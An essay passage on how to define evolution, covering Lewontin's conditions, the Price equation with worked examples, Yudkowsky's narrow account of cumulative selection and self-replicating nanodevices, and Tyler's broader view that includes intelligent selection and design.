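# What counts as evolution: the defining characteristics, and whether the term should cover stars and designed things

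## What a population needs in order to evolve

In biology, evolution is change in the heritable characteristics of a population over successive generations. People outside biology use the word more freely. Astronomers write about stellar evolution, economists about the evolution of firms, and engineers about the evolution of software, and a few researchers now apply evolutionary theory to AI systems that help build other AI systems. It matters whether they all mean the same thing, because biologists have learned a lot about populations of reproducing organisms, and those findings don't necessarily apply to other processes called evolution.

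### Three senses of the word

In its loosest sense, evolution is any change over time, so a star evolves when it burns through its hydrogen and swells into a red giant. Biologists use a stricter definition that also requires inheritance. The University of Minnesota's teaching page *An Introduction to Evolution* illustrates the difference with autumn leaves and eroding mountain ranges. Leaves change color over weeks and mountains wear down over millions of years, but neither change is passed on to offspring.

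In the textbook sense, populations evolve and individuals do not. TalkOrigins' *What is Evolution?* defines evolution as "a process that results in heritable changes in a population spread over many generations." Population geneticists often define it more narrowly, as any change in the frequency of alleles (the alternative forms of a gene) within a population from one generation to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolution* calls this probably the most prevalent understanding of the term. Stars don't meet either definition, and neither do some changes in living things. Europeans, for example, have grown taller over the past few centuries, largely because they eat better. To the extent that diet explains the change, it isn't evolution, because it isn't heritable.

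Both versions deliberately leave out natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways a population can evolve. Mutation turns one allele into another and shifts the frequencies a little. Migrants carry alleles from one population into another. Genetic drift is change through luck in who reproduces. Suppose lightning kills the only three red beetles in a small population of green ones. The allele for red disappears, so the population has evolved by the textbook definition, although red beetles were no worse than green ones at finding food or mates. Drift can spread an allele that helps its bearers, harms them, or makes no difference to them.

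The strictest of the three senses is adaptation by natural selection. Natural selection is change in a population because heritable differences between its members affect how many offspring they leave. An adaptation is a complex feature, such as an eye or a wing, that exists because earlier versions of it helped their bearers reproduce. Such features require cumulative selection, which is selection repeated over many generations, each starting from what the last one preserved. People usually mean this process when they explain an intricate organ by evolution, but a population can evolve in the textbook sense for a very long time without producing such a feature. Darwin did not use the word "evolution" in the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* and wrote instead of "descent with modification."

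### Lewontin's conditions and Maynard Smith's units

The best-known statement of what natural selection needs comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behavior (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
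3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations (fitness is heritable).

He wrote that the population will undergo evolutionary change while these conditions hold. Biologists and philosophers still start from this list. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals*, a 2026 paper, gives variation, fitness differences and heritability as the usual assumption.

Lewontin deliberately kept his principles general. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so the correlation between parents and offspring could come from genes, other material in the cell, or culture. He also didn't require competition for scarce resources. If two bacterial strains have more broth than they can use, their proportions will still change when one divides faster. He didn't restrict the principles to organisms, because anything in nature with variation, reproduction and heritability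 may evolve, and he considered candidates in turn, from molecules to populations.

His molecular example is useful because it is so simple. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copies accumulated, and some contained errors. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double its numbers, while a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. Starting from equal numbers, 41 minutes with the substance present would leave the mutant roughly 1,400 times as common as the original. All three conditions hold in this system, although it contains no cells or organisms.

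Lewontin also described a case to which the principles do not apply. In the account of life's origin that he reported, the earliest organic molecules formed without using existing molecules as templates. He concluded that natural selection was impossible among them because they had no reproduction or heredity. Selection could begin only with droplets that grew, divided and passed on their composition.

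The third principle is too strict in requiring fitness to be heritable, as Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Suppose height is heritable and tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones. Average height will then rise in the next generation, even if tall and short individuals in that generation reproduce equally. Lewontin's revised wording from 1980 requires only that the trait be heritable, meaning that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

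The biologist John Maynard Smith set three criteria for an entity to count as a "unit of evolution." Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report these criteria and trace them back to the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster. The unit must multiply, producing more of its own kind. It must have heredity, so that like produces like. And it must have variability, meaning that heredity is sometimes inexact. If the hereditary differences also affect survival or fecundity, natural selection follows.

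The two lists overlap heavily, but Maynard Smith listed multiplication separately, while Lewontin included it in survival and reproduction. Variability, the capacity to produce new variants, also differs from variation, the differences already present. A population of two strains that copy themselves perfectly and reproduce at different rates meets Lewontin's conditions at first, but once the faster strain has replaced the slower one, nothing is left to select and no new variants will appear. Inexact copying keeps producing new variants. Replicators without it are, in Freitas and Merkle's terms, merely "units of selection."

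Their interest is practical, since they want self-replicating manufacturing machines that *cannot* evolve. This leads them to a case that shows how little heredity requires. A construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, so the defect would be heritable even though the blueprint never changes.

Some authors require more conditions. Nehaniv (2005), in *Self-Replication, Evolvability and Asynchronicity in Stochastic Worlds*, adds finite lifespans and a limit on population size, the scarcity that Lewontin had thought unnecessary. Others require even stronger conditions.

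### The Price equation

Lists of conditions for evolution don't specify how much a population will change. An equation from the early 1970s, by George Price, accounts for the amount of change. The derivation below takes a few lines of algebra and comes from *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020).

Each parent i makes up a share qᵢ of the parental population and has a measurable trait, such as height, with value zᵢ. We match each offspring to one parent, which also works for sexual reproduction if we count successful sperm and eggs instead of whole offspring. Then qᵢ′ is the share of the offspring population that descends from parent i, and zᵢ′ is the average trait value of those offspring. If i labels the tall parents, for example, qᵢ′ is the fraction of offspring that come from tall parents, whatever the offspring's own heights.

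The relative fitness of parent i is the factor by which its share grows, wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ. Relative fitness must average one across the population, because the offspring shares also add up to one. Finally, write Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ for the difference between a parent and the average of its offspring. The change in the population's average trait, Δz̄, is then:

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

= Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

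= (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ) + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The part in parentheses is the average of w times z, minus the average of z. Since w averages one, this equals the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. So:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where E stands for the average over parents. The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when parents with high values of the trait leave more than their share of offspring. The other part is the transmission term, the average difference between offspring and parents, with each parent counted in proportion to its fitness. The weighting is there because a parent that reproduces little has little effect on the next generation, as *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains; a childless parent has none. Copying errors, learning and deliberate redesign all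 enter the equation in the same place, through Δz.

A small example illustrates the two terms. Half the members of a population have trait value 1 and leave 2.2 offspring each on average, while the other half have value 0 and leave 1.8.

| Parents | Share (q) | Trait (z) | Offspring each | Relative fitness (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.5 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Second half | 0.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

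The average trait starts at 0.50. The average of w times z is 0.5 × 1.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0 = 0.55, so the selection term is 0.55 − 0.50 = +0.05. If offspring copy their parents faithfully, every Δz is zero, so the transmission term is zero and the average rises to 0.55. Counting the offspring gives the same answer. A hundred parents leave 200 offspring, and 110 of them have value 1.

Now suppose that offspring do not resemble their parents at all, and every brood averages 0.5. The fitness figures haven't changed, so the selection term is still +0.05. But the offspring of the first half average 0.5 below their parents, and those of the second half average 0.5 above theirs. The transmission term is 0.5 × 1.1 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.9 × (+0.5) = −0.05. The two terms sum to zero, so the average stays at 0.50 even though parents with the trait reproduced more. If resemblance is partial, say with broods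 that average 0.75 and 0.25, the transmission term is −0.025 and the average rises by 0.025, half of the selection term.

The trait can also be fitness itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris 2026) uses this substitution to recover a version of Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of natural selection. Without mutation, mean fitness changes each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, so it never falls. In the example, the variance is 0.04 and the mean is 2.0, so with faithful copying mean fitness should rise by 0.02, to 2.02. This matches the average for the new generation, in which 55 percent leave 2.2 offspring and 45 percent leave 1.8. With mutation, the transmission term is no longer zero. In organisms it is usually negative, because most mutations that affect fitness lower it, so mean fitness need not rise.

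Comparing the terms also shows that conditions like Lewontin's are not strictly sufficient for change. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealth varies, rich parents have more children, and wealth runs in families, yet children tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents. In a numerical version with twelve individuals, the line that best predicts offspring from parents has a slope of 0.74, which is strong heritability. The selection term is about +0.11 and the transmission term about −0.11, so they cancel and the population stays the same even though it meets all three conditions. The conditions still work well enough when inheritance has no systematic bias.

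The equation can also be divided into two terms in more than one way. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, like some other work, pairs fitness with the offspring's trait values instead of the parents', which gives Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz). In the example without resemblance, both terms are now zero, since every brood has the same average whatever its parents' fitness. The first form of the equation therefore describes selection with no lasting effect, while the second describes the same population as having no selection at all. The philosopher Samir Okasha preferred the second form because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term. Godfrey-Smith replies that it lets inheritance into the selection term instead. The quantity Cov(w, Δz) depends on both fitness and inheritance, and it has to be included in one term or the other. His reply seems right,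 and it is a reason not to conclude too much from a positive selection term alone.

### What the equation leaves open

The derivation of the Price equation assumes nothing about how the world works. Offspring need not resemble their parents, or even descend from them. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, notes that the equation holds even if one matches the members of two sets arbitrarily. The two sets can lie in different places instead of at different times. Nothing has to be copied either. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* uses a definition of fitness in which an individual that survives the interval counts among its own offspring, so the equation applies even to a set whose members only persist or perish. Being able to write a Price equation for stars or companies is therefore no evidence that they evolve in any but the loosest sense.

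Critics argue that an equation this general is empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that you win by scoring more goals than the other team. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called it the equivalent of a tautology and said it can fool people into thinking they have built a model. Frank replies that he had called it a mathematical tautology himself and didn't mean this as an insult. Much of mathematics and statistics consists of rewriting a quantity in an equivalent form, which is useful if the new form makes something easier to see. Gardner responds to the football comparison by pointing out that a child learning the game does need to be told that the aim is to score more goals. He thinks the equation gives a general definition of selection, which no model of a particular population could do.

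The two camps disagree about how useful the equation is but largely agree about its logic. It is an identity that holds for any population whose parents and offspring can be matched, and it predicts nothing unless its terms have been measured or there are independent grounds for expecting particular values. In the example above, the rise to 0.55 followed from the offspring numbers and faithful copying, both of which were given. The result for one generation also does not determine the result for the next. If the offspring numbers remain 2.2 and 1.8, the average rises to about 0.60, but the advantage might shrink as the trait becomes common, or the environment might change. Frank accepts that the abstract equation does not contain enough information to follow a population through repeated rounds of selection. Ordinary population-genetic models can do this because they start with more assumptions.

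Chance can also produce a covariance between a trait and the number of offspring parents actually had, which is what the selection term measures. Suppose that the trait in the hundred parents has no effect, so each of the 200 offspring is equally likely to come from either half. The first half will still leave 110 or more offspring about 9 times in 100. The selection term would then be at least +0.05, even though the change was due to drift. With ten thousand parents, a gap of the same proportions would almost never arise by chance, which is why drift matters most in small populations.

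Gardner deals with this by treating fitness as an expected number of offspring, averaged over everything that might have happened, so that chance cancels out. Okasha similarly split each individual's actual offspring count into an expected part and a deviation. Godfrey-Smith doubts that probabilities are enough. He argues that a population can match its expected values by accident, so a close match doesn't show what produced the outcome. He instead requires that differences in the trait partly cause the differences in reproduction. This requirement also separates traits under selection from traits that are merely correlated with them. If high values of two traits tend to occur together, and only the second trait affects reproduction, both will increase, but natural selection has acted only on the second.

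In his own summary, he therefore described evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to inherited variation in its members' characteristics, where that variation causes different rates of reproduction. He excluded change that comes purely from some members dying while others live on, and he acknowledged that this was a decision about how far to extend a category with unclear boundaries.

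## The narrow view: evolution as a demanding set of conditions

Godfrey-Smith treated the category's boundary as a choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote a long series of essays on reasoning in the late 2000s, argued for a narrow one. Part of his argument is about words and would apply to any category that people are tempted to widen. In the other part, which is quantitative, he listed what a population needs before selection can build complex adaptations, and argued that replication and competition alone are far from enough.

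### One word for animals, stars and machines

Yudkowsky (2007) observes in *The Virtue of Narrowness* that more is true of one apple than of all apples. A statement about every apple has to hold for the green ones and the rotten ones too, so fewer statements hold as the category grows. He imagines someone who picks a few unusual pebbles from a beach, names them diamonds, and asks what they share beyond their glitter. A well-meaning friend proposes calling other pebbles diamonds too. If the first person agrees, the inquiry is over, because the larger set may have nothing in common except being pebbles.

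"Evolution" is one of his examples. Biologists use it for the patterns that natural selection produces among things that replicate. Other people use it for stars, whose structure he considers accidental, and for technology, whose structure comes from intelligent designers. He worries that people who use one word for all three tend to assume that what they know about biological evolution also holds for technology.

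He adds an analogy from graph theory, in which each topic is a dot and a line joins any two that are connected. If every pair has a line, the graph contains no more information than one without any lines. It is informative only if some of the lines are missing.

But science often advances by widening categories. Yudkowsky cites Newton as someone who explained gravity without trying to explain money or the heartbeat, yet Newton also brought falling apples and the orbiting Moon under one law, when earlier thinkers had treated earthly and heavenly motion separately. Breadth can't be a fault in itself, so we need a way to tell Newton's kind of widening from the friend's.

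In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, the political scientist Giovanni Sartori (1970) complained that his colleagues compared governments around the world using terms from Western politics, and made those terms fit by letting their meanings go vague. He called this conceptual stretching. To explain what was wrong with it, he distinguished a term's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, the properties a thing must have to qualify.

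A scholar can legitimately extend a term by dropping some of its defining properties. "Civil service" doesn't apply to societies without a formal state, "administration" applies more widely, and "staff" more widely still. Each step gives up some content, but what remains is still precise. Mair (2008) says that concepts must become lighter to travel farther. Scholars stretch a term when they try to cover more cases by blurring its properties instead of removing any.

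Sartori's example of a term that has lost all its limits is "group," as some political theorists used it. They never specified what was not a group, so researchers could never find a non-group, and the theory didn't guide them on what to look for. The later article *Comparing and Miscomparing* (Sartori, 1991) uses the name "cat-dogs" for categories whose members are too unlike each other for any general law to cover them.

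Sartori's rule allows the loose sense of "evolution." "Change over time" is a thin category, but it has an opposite, and an astronomer who says that stars evolve, meaning only that they change over time, makes no mistake. Population geneticists similarly loosen the term when they define evolution as heritable change without requiring natural selection. The stretching begins when someone applies the word to stars or software but still expects what the strict sense implies, such as gradual change or features that promote reproduction. Sartori's account therefore supports Yudkowsky's complaint about false transfer, but it doesn't settle which properties the strict sense should include. That depends on what makes natural selection productive in biology.

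### Metzger's claim and Yudkowsky's list

The quantitative argument grew out of a mailing-list exchange about superintelligent machines. Perry Metzger thought Darwinian evolution would continue among them and compared getting rid of it to getting rid of gravitation. In his view, limited resources and several competing actors that can pass on their characteristics are enough to guarantee selection pressure. Yudkowsky replied with a longer list of requirements, which Metzger (2004) answered item by item in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*. Metzger wrote that many single-celled organisms evolve without having a particular lifespan, that variation arises by itself in time, and that slight advantages grow large through a "compound interest effect." He added that evolution needn't take many generations, since Russian experimenters had produced astonishing changes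 in wild animals within about a dozen.

Yudkowsky (2007) returned to the claim three years later in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He called it qualitative reasoning because it left out how much selection pressure there would be. His own list has seven conditions, and he wrote that if all of them hold, cumulative selection will be strong enough to produce complex adaptations.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
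|---|---|
| The entities replicate | Some entities may outlast others, as some stars do, but new ones don't receive the survivors' features |
| Their characteristics vary substantially | All the variants are nearly alike, so replacing one with another changes little |
| Their reproduction varies substantially | Every type leaves about as many copies as the others, and only chance changes their shares |
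| Characteristics and reproduction stay correlated | A feature that gains ground in one generation loses it in another |
| Distant descendants inherit the characteristics with high fidelity | Each gain fades before later ones can build on it |
| New individuals frequently make up a significant part of the breeding population | The old individuals keep their places, so the population's makeup barely moves |
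| All of this lasts for many iterations | Selection can spread a variant that already exists but can't assemble a new feature with many parts |

The first four conditions resemble Lewontin's, but specify amounts. To show why reproduction has to *differ* between variants, Yudkowsky describes a "Frodo gene" that leads its bearer to save the whole species from extinction. Every member of the species benefits equally, so the bearer's relative fitness is no higher than anyone else's. The selection term in the Price equation is therefore zero, and the gene doesn't become more common.

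The last three conditions concern accumulation, which Lewontin's list doesn't cover. The condition about new individuals also accounts for Metzger's single-celled organisms. Bacteria need not die of old age, but they starve and get eaten, so their populations turn over quickly. His example shows that evolution doesn't require fixed lifespans, but it may still require turnover.

Yudkowsky worded the list as sufficient conditions. To argue that a particular population will not evolve complex adaptations, he also needs the conditions to be necessary, or nearly so. The case for their being necessary rests on arithmetic, most of which he had published two weeks earlier.

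### How far a small advantage goes

A mutation that gives its bearers 1.03 times as many offspring as other individuals, an advantage of s = 0.03, will probably disappear. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, calls this advantage pretty large for a mutation. But a new mutation begins in a single individual, and if the number of copies it leaves varies randomly around an average of 1.03 (a Poisson distribution), there is a 36 percent chance that it leaves none. The risk of loss remains high while there are few carriers. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out in 1927 that the probability of fixation, or spread to the entire population, is roughly 2s, which is 6 percent here. This approximation is good for small advantages in a large population of constant size.

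The same mutation can occur again, but not often. In a population of a million, with 10⁻⁸ copying errors per DNA base per generation, an error at a particular base occurs about once every hundred generations. Only 6 percent of these mutations succeed, so the average wait for a successful one is around 1,700 generations.

A mutation that does succeed then needs time to spread, and a short calculation gives the approximate number of generations. In a population of size N, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts near 1/N. It grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation and ends near N, when only one non-carrier is left. Over the whole process it has grown by a factor of N², so the number of generations t satisfies (1 + s)ᵗ = N². For small s, taking logarithms gives:

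t ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

With N = 100,000 and s = 0.03, this is 2 × 11.51 / 0.03, or about 768 generations. A population five times as large needs only 875, because the time depends on the logarithm of N. A smaller advantage lengthens the time much more. In a population of a million, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage takes 2,763 generations.

So Metzger was right about compound interest, which is exactly what the formula describes. But ten generations of a 3 percent advantage raise the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by only about a third, and fixation in the first example requires a ten-billion-fold increase. The advantage has to compound for hundreds of generations, which is possible only if descendants still have the feature that gave their ancestors the advantage.

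DNA easily meets this requirement. A gene of 1,000 bases averages 1,000 × 768 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.0077 errors over 768 generations, so it has about a 99 percent chance of surviving intact in any one line of descent. If a copying process instead preserved only half of whatever distinguishes a parent from the norm, a quarter would be left after two generations and 6 percent after four. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is that if great-great-grandchildren don't much resemble their great-great-grandparents, selection can accumulate for no more than about four generations.

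The limit can be worked out. Suppose that in every generation the individuals who reproduce exceed the average by an amount S, and that offspring keep a fraction r of their parents' departure from the norm. However long selection continues, the population's average can never get further from the norm than:

S(r + r² + r³ + …) = S × r / (1 − r)

If r is one half, the limit is S, so endless selection achieves no more than one round would with perfect copying. If r is 0.99999, equal to the copying fidelity of a 1,000-base gene, the limit is about 100,000 times S.

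With an ordinary heritability of one half, gains from selection can last. If diet accounts for half of the variation in height, the children of unusually tall parents will be less unusual than their parents. But cells copy the genes behind the other half faithfully, so the part of the gain that reaches the children doesn't fade in later generations. The Russian experimenters got results so quickly partly because they could choose which animals bred, and the animals' existing genetic differences passed on intact. Their success is a good reason not to require thousands of generations for every kind of evolutionary change, but it is much weaker evidence about how long a new organ takes to evolve.

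For complex features, the order in which mutations arise also matters. Suppose allele A is useful by itself, while allele B gives a 5 percent advantage but only in individuals that also have A. When 1 percent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 percent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 percent. Once the whole population has A, B's chance of fixation is 10 percent. So B usually spreads only after A has spread, and a third allele that depends on both spreads only after B. Yudkowsky estimates a thousand generations for each step and several million years for a complex adaptation.

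B can be useful before the allele it depends on has spread to the whole population. On the calculation above, a successful allele reaches half of the population in half the time, or 384 generations in the first example, and B then gets half of its advantage. But a feature with many parts needs each of its genes to be nearly universal. A reply under the post gives the example of an eye that depends on a hundred genes. If each gene were independently present in 99 percent of the population, only 37 percent of individuals would have the full set. With a thousand genes, about one individual in 23,000 would have it.

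Useful mutations in many genes spread at the same time, and the remaining genes can change later. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) criticizes a calculation that instead requires all of an organism's genes to acquire their adaptive variants in the same trial, which would take a number of years with more than 34,000 zeroes. The figure of 768 generations is for a single gene, and only genes that depend on one another have to change one after another.

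### Machines that copy themselves without evolving

Yudkowsky's test case is a hypothetical molecular device that builds copies of itself from surrounding atoms. Such devices would replicate and compete for limited material, so they satisfy Metzger's description. They could also copy digital instructions accurately through thousands of generations, which removes the problem of fading inheritance. One might therefore expect them to evolve at least as well as bacteria do.

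The designers could prevent this by removing the variation. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, had suggested encrypting the devices' instructions so that changing one bit would scramble the whole decrypted text. Almost any mutation would then be fatal. Mistakes during assembly would not be heritable either, because the faulty device would still hold and pass on a correct copy of the instructions.

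One exception is the faulty robot arm that builds faulty arms, which Freitas and Merkle also discuss. Yudkowsky calls such errors prions, after the misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. He supposes that a device normally takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and that a lucky prion, which leaves out one carbon atom, cuts this to 999.99999 seconds. The prion is heritable and improves reproduction every time, so the correlation between having it and copying quickly is perfect. But the selection term in the Price equation is a *covariance*, which also depends on the size of the differences. If half the devices have the prion, its share grows by about two billionths per doubling of the population, compared with 0.05 in one generation for the trait in the earlier example with 2.2 and 1.8 offspring.

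The devices would also run out of generations. Starting from equal numbers, the faster strain would need 100 million doublings to become twice as common as the slower one. By a common estimate, the visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a population that began with one device would exceed that number after 266 doublings, or a little over three days. By then the faster strain would be ahead by about two parts in a million. Once the devices had used up the available material, they might rarely be replaced, because diamond is much more stable than protein. Yudkowsky suggests that if they consumed the Earth, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died.

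So limited resources don't guarantee selection and can even stop it, unless individuals keep dying and freeing up material for new ones. The case is a valid counterexample to Metzger's general claim, but whether real machines would behave this way depends on what their designers do. A commenter under the post objected that decryption takes effort and that a device with encrypted instructions couldn't adapt to parasites or a changing environment, so competition might favor machines without this protection. Another asked why a simple check for copying errors wouldn't be enough. Someone replied, probably correctly, that a device with a damaged checker could still work and pass on later errors, while one with a damaged decryption routine couldn't read its own instructions.

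A further comment raises a more serious difficulty by supposing that the devices have a separate circuit that shuts down replication after a while, and that a mutation disables this circuit in one device. That device's descendants would multiply without limit. Nothing complex would have evolved, and selection would have acted only once, but the result could be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's list identifies populations that can evolve intricate new features, but it is a poor guide to which ones are safe, because losing a part takes very little selection and can be enough to cause harm.

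### What the narrow term licenses one to predict

If a population does meet the conditions, and its variation arises blindly, a biologist can predict quite a lot about its features without having watched them evolve:

- No foresight. Allele B cannot spread today because it will be useful once A arrives. A programmer, in contrast, can write one part of a program in anticipation of another and finish a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.
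- Gradual change through working intermediates. Each version of a feature has to work well enough for its bearers to reproduce. According to Yudkowsky, biologists knew of only three freely rotating wheels in nature, among them the bacterial flagellum. A likely reason is that half a wheel is of little use.
- Inherited flaws. Selection starts from what already exists, so awkward arrangements persist when every small step away from them would make things worse. In vertebrate eyes, the nerve fibers run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. Octopus eyes have no such flaw.
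- Features that serve their own copying. A gene spreads because of its effect on the number of its copies, whatever it does for the species. Some genes spread by getting into more than half of their bearer's sperm, even though they make the bearer less fertile.
- Frequent use. A 3 percent advantage that applies in only one generation out of a hundred averages 0.03 percent, which gives it a 0.06 percent chance of fixation. Yudkowsky's example is psychic powers. If they had evolved, we should see people using them all the time.

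Separate lineages are also expected not to acquire traits from each other. If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes don't inherit it. This expectation has known exceptions, since bacteria exchange genes, viruses sometimes carry genes between species, and related species interbreed.

These expectations are useful because they could turn out to be wrong. Darwin wrote in the *Origin* that his theory would collapse if anyone found a structure in one species that had formed exclusively for the good of another. If evolution means only that things change over time, no comparable discovery would count against it. The expectations also depend on particular conditions. Without high-fidelity inheritance, for example, there is no reason to expect a long series of improvements, and a designer who can foresee the result doesn't need working intermediates. Yudkowsky uses "false transfer" to mean applying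 the expectations without checking these conditions, as when someone calls a process evolution because it involves competition and then expects it to be gradual and shortsighted.

### Were the conditions chosen to fit an equation?

Some readers objected that Yudkowsky's conditions are arbitrary. He presents them as a lesson of the Price equation, but there seems to be no reason to limit "evolution" to processes that fit one equation. The word could still be helpful as an analogy for other processes.

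His presentation leaves him open to this objection. He gives the equation without its transmission term, mentions only in passing that imperfect inheritance requires a correction, and writes that the equation operates only to the extent that characteristics are heritable. That is true of the shortened form, but the full equation also holds for sets that meet none of his conditions. If the list were meant to define where the equation applies, it would be far too strict.

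But most of the argument doesn't need the Price equation. The time to fixation follows from compound growth, and the fading of inherited gains follows from multiplying one half by itself. Both calculations concern whether selection can build a complex adaptation. The equation makes it easier to see why the conditions matter. For selection to build such an adaptation, the selection term has to be large and keep the same sign, and the transmission term must not cancel it.

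The conditions are also vague. Yudkowsky doesn't say how much variation is "substantial" or how often is "frequent," so a population may meet them to some extent. Sartori thought questions of degree were legitimate once one had settled what was being measured, which here is how much adaptation selection can accumulate. A threshold would depend on the feature, because an eye requires far more rounds of selection than a change in coat color.

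Making complex adaptation the test of evolution is still a choice. A bacterial strain that becomes resistant to an antibiotic through one mutation has evolved by both the population geneticists' definition and Lewontin's, and it would be odd to deny this because the process took only one step. The list of conditions is therefore better suited to predicting when complex adaptations with the familiar marks of natural selection will arise than to defining evolution. Anyone who expects such adaptations in a population that falls well short of the conditions needs some other reason.

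## The broad view: any process of variation and selection

Some writers think that biology's own definition of evolution is wide enough to include deliberate design. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky complained about people calling both natural selection and intelligence-driven processes "evolutionary." A commenter replied that those people were correct, because evolution is about variation and selection in populations, and the definition doesn't require variation to be random or selection to be unthinking. The commenter concluded that genetic engineering is a type of evolution, and said that anyone could check this in a textbook.

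The reader was almost certainly Tim Tyler, who has written dozens of essays and blog posts on evolution, culture and machine intelligence. A neighboring comment links to his essay *Evolution Sees!*, in which he defends the same position.

### What the textbooks leave open

The textbooks do support Tyler on the source of variation. According to *How Do IDiots Define Evolution?* (2013), a blog post about creationists' definitions of the term, most textbooks use some form of the TalkOrigins definition, which is heritable change in a population over many generations. This definition doesn't depend on where the change came from. If doctors edit a gene in an embryo and the child later passes it on, allele frequencies have changed, so excluding the case requires an added condition. Lewontin's three principles don't require random variation either.

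But the textbook definition requires inheritance, which Tyler's comment leaves out, and doesn't require selection, which he treats as essential. Under the textbook definition, a population of beetles evolves when lightning happens to kill the red ones, while the replacement of one car model by another doesn't count as evolution unless someone can explain how cars inherit traits. Tyler also wrote that evolution includes intelligent design among its fundamental mechanisms "by its very definition." That goes too far, because a definition can cover a mechanism without making it fundamental.

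Yudkowsky did not object to wide categories, since his post describes how he arrived at one. He had been thinking of natural selection and human intelligence as a dichotomy. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect that narrowly constrained which futures could happen, and this gave him a third example. He grouped all three as "optimization processes," which squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. So he agrees with Tyler that selection and design have something in common, but he objects to calling both evolution because he thinks the name leads people to assume that what is true of one is true of the other.

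### Minds that choose and minds that design

In *Self-Directed Evolution*, Tyler divides the evolutionary process into two halves. One generates variations in inherited information, and the other determines which variants persist. When intelligence affects the first half, he calls it intelligent mutation. When it affects the second, he calls it intelligent selection. Either can occur without the other, so there are four possible combinations, for example:

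| | No mind picks the survivors | A mind picks the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| **Undirected variation** | Bacteria in a dose of antibiotic | A female bird choosing among displaying males |
| **Designed variation** | An engineered gene that escapes into a wild population | An engineer who tests her designs and keeps the best |

Tyler argues that intelligent selection is very old. In many animals, females use their brains to choose between displaying males, so a mind helps decide which genes reach the next generation. Males that fight each other have to judge when to attack and when to run. His third example is the Baldwin effect, in which behavior that animals learn changes which genes selection favors. Some birds learned to open milk bottles, and others learned it from them. Once birds drink milk, selection favors lactose tolerance and anything that makes them better at opening bottles. This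 only illustrates the mechanism, since Tyler offers no evidence that the birds' genes changed.

*Evolution Sees!* arranges such cases in historical order. Tyler wrote it to argue against the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had compared natural selection to a blind watchmaker that cannot plan. Tyler accepts the comparison for the earliest life. He argues that selection began to involve observations and predictions once animals had eyes and brains, and that variation began to involve them once there were engineers. He concludes that human beings are largely the product of choices by intelligent agents.

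This is a good argument against a sharp boundary between natural and intelligent selection, but a much weaker argument that evolution has foresight. A female who prefers a bright male doesn't choose him for carrying an allele that will become useful once another one arrives a thousand generations later. The birds in Tyler's example chose the milk, but lactose tolerance still had to arise through an undirected mutation. The narrow view's predictions about organisms therefore hold for nearly all of his biological examples. Intelligent mutation challenges those predictions, because an engineer can install two interdependent genes at once.

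Tyler anticipates part of this objection. He grants that a whole need not share the properties of its parts (a flock of seagulls has no beak) and considers whether the predictions of many animals might cancel out. He answers that forecasts of snow in England and of the weather in Australia are separate and shouldn't be averaged, and that many individuals usually predict an event better than one does. That is often true when everyone is estimating the same quantity. But animals choosing mates aren't all trying to estimate what would be good for their species in the distant future, so combining their choices doesn't produce a forecast of it. Tyler comes close to admitting this in *Self-Directed Evolution*, where he compares evolution to a crowd of intelligent people that may not behave very intelligently.

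### From Campbell to generalised Darwinism

Writers used the term "evolution" broadly before modern genetics. The philosopher Herbert Spencer wrote in 1862 that there was "one Evolution going on everywhere after the same manner." The version that most influenced later writers came from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Susan Blackmore's *Memetics does provide a useful way* credits him with the phrase "blind variation with selective retention," which he used in 1960 to describe how knowledge grows.

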